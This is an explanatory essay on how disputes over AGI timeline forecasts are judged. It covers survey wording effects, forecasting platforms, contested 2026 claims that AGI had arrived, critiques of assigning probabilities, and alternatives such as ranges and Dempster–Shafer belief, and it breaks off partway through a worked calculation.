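# How disputes over AGI timelines are judged when forecasting methods are contested

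## What AGI forecasts predict and who disputes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a view of when AGI, or AI at some other stated level, will arrive. Published timelines range from claims that AGI is already here to dates well into the next century. Timelines matter partly because the pursuit of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment, as the journalist George Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, 2026). The article also traces how far the term's meaning has drifted. People who disagree about the date often also disagree about what would make any date believable. Some work with probabilities, models and scored track records, while others think no method can justify a number for an event of this kind.

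### The parts of a forecast

A full forecast specifies a milestone and the probability that it will have been reached by each year. Ideally, the milestone comes with resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding later whether it has been reached.

Headlines about AGI forecasts usually give a single date and leave out the range of uncertainty. That date is usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Sometimes it is the mode, the single most likely date, which can be years away from the median. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already, the most likely year is the first, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it did not arrive in an earlier one. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in the fifth year, when it reaches about 56%, and there is still roughly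 a 20% chance that AGI has not arrived after ten years. The same forecast could therefore be reported as "most likely next year", "about five years" or "quite possibly more than ten".

AGI forecasts tend to stretch further after the median than before it. In autumn 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, for the first "general AI system" had a median of November 2030 and a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The range extended almost six years after the median but less than three years before it. At the same time, the median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027, so the site had two median dates for AGI, about three years apart.

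Forecasters use several methods to estimate when AGI will arrive. In a survey, organisers put the same questions to many researchers and pool the answers. Expert judgement is one informed person's reading of the evidence, such as a laboratory head's. Tournaments, and standing platforms like Metaculus, collect probabilities on many questions and score them once the outcomes are known. A compute model estimates how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, then projects when a developer could afford it. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the length of task that AI can finish, into the future. A scenario is a dated story of how events might unfold, sometimes with a model behind it. None of these methods is generally trusted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that there are "no established methods"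 of making such judgements well, and that people therefore have to combine various noisy methods.

### Who disagrees with whom

Quantitative forecasters treat a probability as a statement of uncertainty that others can check later. Their strictest critics reject any probability for AGI. These critics argue that nothing in the past resembles AGI closely enough to provide a base rate, and that there is no tested theory of what it would take to build, so any probability is only a guess that looks like a measurement.

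Many of the sharpest arguments, though, are between people who accept numerical forecasts but dispute a particular way of producing them. For example, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews five groups of forecasters and puts some weight on all of them, but finds none especially reliable. Company leaders see the next systems first but have reasons to hype them. Published researchers know the technology, but a specialist in one type of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the field.

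In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI as a basis for government action. But they see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, because milestones come often enough for a forecaster to build up a record. They ask of these forecasts whether the milestone is worth forecasting.

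### Two wordings, seventy years apart

An October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, shows most plainly how much forecasts depend on the milestone. It received answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two questions about AI overtaking people at everything.

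One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other concerned "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both included instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job.

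The 1,714 respondents who answered about tasks gave, when pooled, a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who answered about occupations gave a 50% chance by 2116. Even the early ends differ, with a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. (These are not the dates that the middle respondent gave. Each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, and they then averaged the curves. 2047 is the year in which the average curve crosses one half.)

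The second date seems inconsistent with the first. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the respondents put it 69 years later. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 round of 352 researchers, gives a forecast of 122 years until full automation.

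Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differed, but they point to two differences in how the questions were asked. First, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Second, before answering the question about occupations, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make the automation of all occupations seem further off. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues add that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have forecast adoption despite the instruction not to. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have imagined a few jobs that people would keep for themselves, such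 as the priesthood, or may not have thought very hard.

A smaller change in wording also moved the forecast date, even though the milestone was described identically. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and named the years. The other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and named the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers gave the two equal weight.

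A less demanding definition does not clearly bring an earlier date either. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required only that machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of forecasts made up to early 2023, lists that survey's 50% date as 2060. The 2022 AI Impacts survey, whose stricter definition covered "every task", also had a 50% date of 2060. The surveys were three years apart and used different samples, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the suspicion that many respondents answer a vague question about human-level AI regardless of the definition they are given.

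The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which people took as a dramatic change in expert opinion after ChatGPT. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" makes about five times as much difference. Someone can accurately quote the 2047 date for tasks to make researchers sound impatient, or the 2116 date for occupations to make them sound relaxed. The survey is therefore a weak source for a particular year. It better supports the modest conclusion 80,000 Hours draws, that in 2023 a significant fraction of the field thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility and many others did not.

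### A 96% forecast that its critics accept

Survey respondents had to imagine their milestone from a sentence or two. Forecasting platforms try to improve on this by writing out the rules. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), posted on Metaculus in December 2016, became one of the site's best-known forecasts about AI.

The title suggests AGI. The rules describe an exam. Three expert interviewers put identical questions, over two hours, to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, all from top research universities. The interviewers choose questions that favour the students. Everyone may use the internet, and nobody may consult another person. (The wording has had a second life in *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a market on the prediction site Manifold with an earlier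 deadline.)

In 2024 the pooled forecast from more than 1,300 people was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor called this remarkable and said that if they took it as a forecast of AGI, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority. They agreed with the 96% under the question's own definition, but objected that the definition is "so watered down that it doesn't mean much for policy". They argued that AI's good exam results don't show whether it will replace workers. Exams given to AI have little construct validity, meaning that the scores don't measure what people want to know.

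So two prominent critics and a crowd of forecasters agreed on the probability but disagreed about what the event would mean if it happened. Better forecasting techniques could not have narrowed that disagreement.

Forecasters also disagreed more than the headline figure showed. In October 2024 the page for Anthony's question gave a median of 97.5% and a mean of 83.2%, so the less confident half of the forecasts must have averaged below 70%. A year later the pooled figure was again 96%, by then from about 2,800 forecasters.

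Metaculus has a more demanding question, about the first "general AI system", with four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers these too strict because one requires general robotic ability, and robots lag behind, so an AI that could do most remote office work might still fail. It also considers them too lax because none tests whether a system can pursue a goal over a long period or come up with new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet all four without being able to do most remote jobs.

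Fixed wording does have one clear advantage, which is that a shift in the forecast can't come from a new definition. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on that question gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 in February 2026. By the autumn, the median was November 2030. The four conditions had not changed, so the shift reflects a change in what forecasters expected of AI or in who was forecasting.

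### AGI declared and denied in 2026

Company leaders mostly talk about AGI without written criteria for judging whether it has arrived. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the spring of 2026 that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already been achieved. His standard was an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

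On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman's estimate rose to "I think we're there". Brockman added that readers could decide for themselves whether the model qualified, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. At the same briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these words as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. Only days before, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had called it "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Huang then announced on X that "AGI has arrived", having made a similar announcement about half a year earlier.

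Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, rejected each of these claims that AGI had arrived. Earlier in the year, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had answered a Nature essay that argued AGI was already here. They argued that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people who see AGI in today's systems have quietly replaced this meaning with success on benchmarks or a share of economically useful work. On the day of the Astra launch, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) granted that the model looked like a genuine advance but expected it to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus also answered Huang, saying that declaring AGI without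 first defining it muddies the debate and that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions.

Marcus is right about the missing definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold, though OpenAI had several to choose from. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also has a benchmark close to that idea, GDPval, which is built from tasks in 44 occupations. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials omitted it. A high GDPval score would not have proved AGI, because the tasks are single assignments and a job lasts months, but it would have been closer to the charter's description than a mathematics test.

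The complaint about shifting definitions also applies to definitions that exclude machines. Musser writes that for decades the field responded to each advance, in chess, Go or conversation, by moving the line so that machines still fell short, whereas the leading laboratories now try to erase it. Some researchers with no commercial stake in Astra also think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already general, since people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them for. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate scales, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but not very good. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, instead wants a system that learns from far less reading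 than a person does, and by that standard AGI has not arrived. Astra's test results would not settle which of them is using the word correctly.

### Criteria that can be scored and criteria that matter

People can score a forecast only if they can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Question writers therefore look for events that a stranger could check, but events that are easier to check tend to be less relevant to what people wanted to know.

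An extreme case was a Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of GPT-5's release, that the model was AGI. The question measured what a company would say, and it resolved cleanly to "no".

OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used a similar criterion, tying AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Trenches. Accountants could audit that figure, but a product might earn that much without matching people at most tasks, and an AI that did match them might lose money in a price war. The companies amended the deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments no longer depend on its technical progress. Brockman's statement in September welcoming the "AGI era" therefore didn't affect those payments.

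Criteria that look precise can still be ambiguous. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires an AI to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. A forecast that AI would pass 90% in 2026 would be right or wrong depending on which software counted, and few forecasters would have thought to specify that. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also warns that a perfect score is not proof of AGI, so the forecast would not have settled the larger argument.

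Loose criteria create a different problem, because they can leave a forecast impossible to settle. Suppose someone had predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026. Today that person could cite Brockman and Huang, an opponent could cite Marcus, and neither could show the other to be wrong, because they never agreed on what would count as AGI. People who make vague forecasts or vague denials take little risk, since some respectable person will usually say they were right.

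Some researchers have proposed standards meant to track what matters about AI while still being measurable, though all are harder to judge than an exam score. Narayanan and Kapoor would like forecasts of real-world effects, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, but admit that these are harder to define and measure unambiguously. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading laboratory would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. That is close to what matters for the speed of AI research, but outsiders would have trouble observing it. Marcus, who has objected to other people's tests, has agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten very different tasks, of which an AI would have to complete at least eight to give strong evidence of generality.

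Another approach is to ask about many small achievements instead of one large one. Besides two broad milestones, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry, building a payment website and proving publishable theorems. None of these tasks is AGI, but each forecast can be checked on its own. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the laundry and the theorems would have to explain those errors even without an agreed definition of AGI.

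## The case against giving AGI a probability, and the replies

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, a critic could still ask why anyone should believe a particular probability. Narayanan and Kapoor ask this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI. Most probabilities people encounter come from a solid method, so a number tends to seem more trustworthy than a verbal judgement even when both are guesses.

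They object to using extinction probabilities in public policy, but not to academics forecasting extinction or companies consulting such forecasts privately. Parts of their argument are also relevant to AGI dates.

### Three ways to convince a sceptic

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

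An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident by induction, using the records of a reference class of similar drivers. The insurer has to decide who counts as similar, and different choices might change the estimate by about 20%, which is accurate enough for the business. Political events leave more room for choice. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet a forecaster could have treated it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction caused by AI, the proposed reference classes include extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all because none is relevant to whether people could build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

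Deduction can give a probability for an event nobody has seen if there is a reliable theory. Asteroid impacts are the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often impacts larger than any on record occur. Data from nuclear tests, plus some physics, show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two gives the probability of a catastrophic impact. Narayanan and Kapoor know of nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI would need about as many computations as a human brain and then estimate how many the brain performs, but both steps are much less reliable than the asteroid calculations.

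The remaining basis for a probability is people's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave practically zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

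A good track record might be a reason to trust someone who cannot explain an estimate. But if an accurate election forecaster announced an alien landing, few people would believe it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think skill at ordinary questions is no better a guide to extinction. (They also argue that scores cannot in practice expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare events.)

They add that even a good model would leave some guesswork, since no model can give the probability that it is wrong. This is also true of the asteroid estimate, so it doesn't set AI apart, but the two estimates differ in how much of the final figure is guesswork.

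### From extinction to arrival dates

The complaint about theory applies fully to AGI dates. Narayanan and Kapoor give the comparison with the brain as an example of a weak theory, and that comparison is a way to estimate when AGI will arrive. It does not address extinction.

Their other two complaints have less force against forecasts of AGI than against forecasts of extinction. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, but AI has passed many lesser milestones, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can build up a record on those. Judges can also score a forecast of AGI by 2030 in a few years, whereas nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. And since many forecasters give AGI within a few decades a substantial probability, the difficulty with rare events mostly disappears, except for short deadlines. If one person gives AGI by next summer a 1% chance and another gives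 it 0.01%, they could repeat the exercise for many years without learning whose forecasts were better.

The argument is therefore weakest against forecasts of narrow milestones a few years away and strongest against forecasts of broad milestones many decades away, such as the survey date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. No tested theory supports that date, and few of the researchers surveyed will live to see whether they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor call pooled survey figures "misinformative" when organisers simply collect numbers from researchers, and advise policymakers to ignore such figures.

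Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one has yet given the public a good reason to rely on any estimate of AI risk. They largely accept that people may give probabilities to unique events, and they grant that better evidence could one day make such estimates usable. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast, misses this point when it attributes their essay to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational beliefs come in degrees that obey the rules of probability.

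### Predicting discoveries

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a more radical objection, which would apply even to forecasters with excellent records. It comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, and Vaden Masrani quotes it in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because a person who could state tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history.

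In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch gave the podcaster Joseph Walker the example of someone in 1900 forecasting the future of energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecast would have left out nuclear power. Even a forecaster who had somehow heard about nuclear power would have wrongly concluded that the world would soon need much less fossil fuel and would avoid global warming. Nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would later turn people against nuclear power.

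This objection clearly applies to AGI if building it takes new ideas, as Deutsch thinks it does. According to Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, he expects the sign of AGI to be a theory that explains what general intelligence is, and he sees no such theory yet. Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. He contrasts laws, which hold everywhere and always, with trends, which can stop. Astronomers can use the law of gravity to predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty, because growth is a trend that stops.

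Popper was right that nobody can predict the content of a discovery, but a forecast of AGI doesn't have to describe how AGI will work. A patent office can estimate next year's applications without knowing the inventions, and a drug company can estimate how many of its candidate drugs will succeed without knowing which. Popper himself allowed social scientists to predict that certain things will happen under certain conditions. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Masrani that predicting AI differs from predicting the climate in degree, not in kind. Masrani answers that climate scientists have physical laws to work with, while AGI forecasters have only trends. The difference is real but partial, because the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon people emit, and therefore on inventions nobody has made yet.

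Deutsch's own standard permits some forecasts of things that depend on future knowledge. He told Walker that people might one day learn to move Mars, so even its orbit depends on future knowledge. He still accepts predictions of the orbit because a good explanation supports them. By that standard, an AGI forecaster needs a good explanation of, for example, why more computation should lead to general intelligence. A forecaster could in principle meet this requirement, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a theory.

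In a conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*), Deutsch guessed that people would be dealing with AI and not AGI "for a very long time yet". He distinguishes a conjecture like this, which others can criticise, from a prophecy. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance could call that a conjecture too, but the two would still disagree about whether to put a number on it. Deutsch thinks that a number for AI doom only describes what is in someone's head, and that the real probability is unknowable.

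### Randomness and ignorance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight made a related distinction between risk, where people know the odds, as with dice or fire insurance, and what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where they have no basis for any odds. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, set a similar limit on his own method, as Walker reminded Deutsch. Savage thought it made sense only in "small worlds", where people can consider the possible outcomes before they act. In large worlds, such as the economy, they have to deal with problems as they arise.

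Most real questions involve both randomness and ignorance. Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, because you have seen one star, and at most 4/6, because all three hidden sides could also have stars. If the hidden sides are like the visible ones, it is 1/3. You could find the true chance by looking at the hidden sides, but not by studying how dice roll.

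Uncertainty about the date of AGI also combines chance and ignorance. Chance events such as a war or a financial crash could delay research, and we don't know whether today's methods can lead to AGI at all. Lohn argues that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI risk, and that a single probability is a poor way to express it.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

The best-known defence of such probabilities is *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that words are less precise than numbers. Sending people to Pluto by 2050 and sending them to the Andromeda galaxy are both very unlikely, but not equally so. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% chance of reaching Mars than for a 25% chance, yet "unlikely" could mean either. Alexander also denies that exact numbers give false precision, citing research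 showing that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

People can still misunderstand each other when they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. This bewildered experts, many of whom would consider 15% terrifying. But if she had said "unlikely" instead of giving a number, the difference would probably have gone unnoticed.

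Alexander also denies that a probability has to show how much its author knows. He would give heads a 50% chance for a fair coin, for a coin with an unknown bias, and for a mysterious process whose two outcomes someone has secretly labelled heads and tails. In his view, the number expresses how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence behind it can ask. He says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%.

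Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attack this use of 50%, the weakest part of Alexander's case, in their podcast episode *contra scott alexander on probability*. Suppose we ask someone who knows nothing about AI whether AGI will arrive before 2040. Treating yes and no as equally likely gives 50%. If we instead offer "before 2040", "between 2040 and 2080" and "later or never", treating the options as equally likely gives 33% for the same event. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't determine a number. Alexander can give up this point without much loss, because he also says that nobody is that ignorant. Everyone knows, for example, that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

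Alexander's strongest evidence is the record of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Events to which they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used their figures would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. If Samotsvety gives the impeachment of a president a 17% chance, Alexander sees no reason not to call that the chance of the event. But Samotsvety built this record on questions that had answers fairly soon. Alexander admits that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held", and nobody has yet shown that anyone's number for AGI is as reliable as Samotsvety's 17%.

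Defenders also argue that numbers make people accountable, because a person who gives many events a 5% chance will look foolish if a third of them happen. Numbers also let outsiders see how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukrainian territory before 2023 a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. In his conversation with Deutsch, hosted by Walker, Pinker added that having to bet discourages people from telling a good story to please an audience. Deutsch doubted this, since roulette does not seem to make gamblers more sensible, but he likes prediction markets because they reward people who know things. For AGI, records of past forecasts can at least identify people whom AI progress keeps surprising.

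If nobody can justify a 20% chance of AGI by 2030, nobody can justify calling the chance negligible either. A government that plans as though AGI were decades away is relying on an equally unsupported estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to the same criticism. They say that nobody has a sound basis for estimating extinction risk from AI, but also that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase that risk. They promised to defend the second claim in a later essay.

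### Does acting imply a probability?

Some defenders go further and claim that anyone who acts already has a probability in mind, so people who refuse to state one are only hiding it. Suppose a city can spend $1 million now to prepare for AGI, and will lose $10 million if it doesn't prepare and AGI arrives by 2035. On average, the spending pays off if the probability of AGI by 2035 is above 10%. A mayor who refuses to spend the money therefore seems to think the probability is lower.

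At most, this shows that the mayor's probability is below 10%, which could mean 9% or zero. If the mayor's belief is a range, it may not show even that. Two mayors might both think that the evidence supports anything from 5% to 30%. For them, doing nothing would cost between $0.5 million and $3 million on average, while preparing would cost a certain $1 million. One mayor spends the money to avoid the worst average loss, while the other doesn't because the case isn't clear enough to justify spending taxpayers' money. They act differently on the same belief, so an observer cannot work out the belief from the action.

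Savage gave a more rigorous version of the claim by proving that people whose choices meet certain consistency conditions act as if they had a single probability for each event. People who hold a range of probabilities can break those conditions, for example by being unable to rank two options. The dispute is then about whether breaking them is irrational.

Using a range of probabilities instead of a single one can lead someone to pass up a certain gain, as a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga shows. Suppose someone thinks the probability of AGI by 2035 is between 10% and 80%. The first bet loses $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins $15 if it does not. The second wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it does not. At 80% the first bet loses $5 on average, and at 10% the second loses $7.50, so a cautious person might refuse both. But taking both guarantees a gain of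 $5. Someone with a range can avoid this mistake by considering the bets together, which takes more planning than someone with a single probability would need.

People can act without settling on a single probability, but they still need a way to choose. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, suggests a method that uses no numbers. People propose actions, criticise them for as long as the importance of the decision warrants, and choose the one that survives best. If several survive, they continue until one is left. This reasonably describes much good decision-making, but it doesn't tell a mayor what to do if two options remain when the budget is due. And one of the most common criticisms of any plan is that it prepares for something too unlikely to matter, which is a judgment about probability.

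### Who has to justify a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard than gamblers. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because others can decline the bet. But a government that acts on a probability forces the consequences on people who may not believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. A government that imposed one would have to explain to the companies and people who benefit from open models why a speculative risk justifies the sacrifice.

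Alexander argues that an expert's probability refers people to the expert's reasons. He considers "Yoshua Bengio says 20%" the same sort of statement as "climatologists believe that global warming is real", and says people who want the arguments can read Bengio's work. This fairly answers the complaint that probabilities replace reasoning, but it doesn't satisfy the public standard. The reasons for believing climatologists include measurements and tested physics that a government can show to an opponent. An opponent who reads the arguments about AI risk finds that experts disagree about them.

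Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who argue for restricting freedom. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate extinction risk, partly because people use high estimates, not low ones, to argue for restrictions. If someone used low estimates that way, Narayanan and Kapoor would want those scrutinized too.

This is persuasive where a policy takes away a freedom. It is less persuasive where doing nothing also harms people without their consent. If AGI arrives soon and a government has made no plans for workers who lose their jobs, those workers suffer because the government assumed it had plenty of time. They could reasonably reject that assumption too. A government therefore cannot use the principle to decide which AGI date to believe, though the principle does give it grounds to demand better reasons for a ban than for a retraining programme. Narayanan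 and Kapoor similarly think forecasts need less justification when governments use them for lower-stakes purposes, such as preparing for economic disruption.

### Alternatives to a single probability

The simplest alternative to a single probability is a range, such as 10% to 40% for AGI by 2035. A range conveys a forecaster's ignorance more honestly but is harder to score, and a forecaster who makes it wide enough can never be wrong. Most scoring systems require one number. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these systems encourage a forecaster with a wide range in mind to report its mean, and the reader then cannot tell how wide the range was.

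Another option is to keep the number and add a rating of how much confidence it deserves. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how officials use uncertain judgements, base confidence on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Suppose two advisers give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. One expects to learn little in the next year, while the other expects a major experiment to move the estimate to 10% or 60%. A minister might act at once on the first adviser's estimate but wait for the experiment before acting on the second's. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on poor evidence and that reasonable people differ widely about them.

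A forecaster can also replace one remote question with a series of nearer ones. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project involving Tetlock, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI disasters of different sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill 10% of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of the largest at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Smaller disasters are more likely to happen, so people can check those forecasts and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. Astronomers use small asteroids in a similar way, but they have a physical model that connects small impacts with large ones, and nobody has such a model for AI accidents.

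Governments can also look for policies that do reasonably well whenever AGI arrives, without estimating how likely each date is. The example below shows one way to do this, using invented costs in billions of dollars.

| Policy | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years | AGI in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Modest preparations | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 50 | 60 |

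For each date, the government compares the cost of every policy with that of the cheapest one. Waiting could cost up to $70 billion more than the cheapest policy, and a crash programme up to $60 billion more. Modest preparations would never cost more than $20 billion extra, so they are the safest choice. The calculation uses no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on the estimated costs. If modest preparations did little good in the three-year case and cost $95 billion instead of $50 billion, they could cost $65 billion extra, and the crash programme would become the safest choice. The result also depends on which dates are considered, and someone had to judge that three years was worth including but three months was not.

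Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. When the uncertainty is about AGI dates, a policy would also have to work well enough if AGI came very soon.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn's brief uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence, to put a number on ignorance. Instead of a single probability, an expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Lohn calls the first number Belief. Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance, or everything the evidence does not rule out. For the die with three hidden sides, the three numbers for rolling a star are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so Plausibility is 4/6. To recover an ordinary probability, Lohn divides Belief by the total certainty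 for and against the event, which gives 1/3.

Separating evidence for, evidence against and ignorance can reveal what people disagree about. In an earlier study, a group of sceptics gave AI catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and a concerned group gave it 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. The sceptics might assign 0.0005 to evidence for catastrophe, 0.4995 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance, while the concerned group might assign 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. The groups would then agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups whether they meant this, so it is unknown whether they did.

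Lohn also works through ways to combine experts. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of an event and another is 20% certain. The event in the brief is a catastrophe, but the arithmetic would be the same for AGI by 2035. If both experts mean that they are otherwise certain it will not happen, their numbers are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). The calculation then has three steps:

1. Multiply the numbers on which the experts agree. For the event, 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Against it, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
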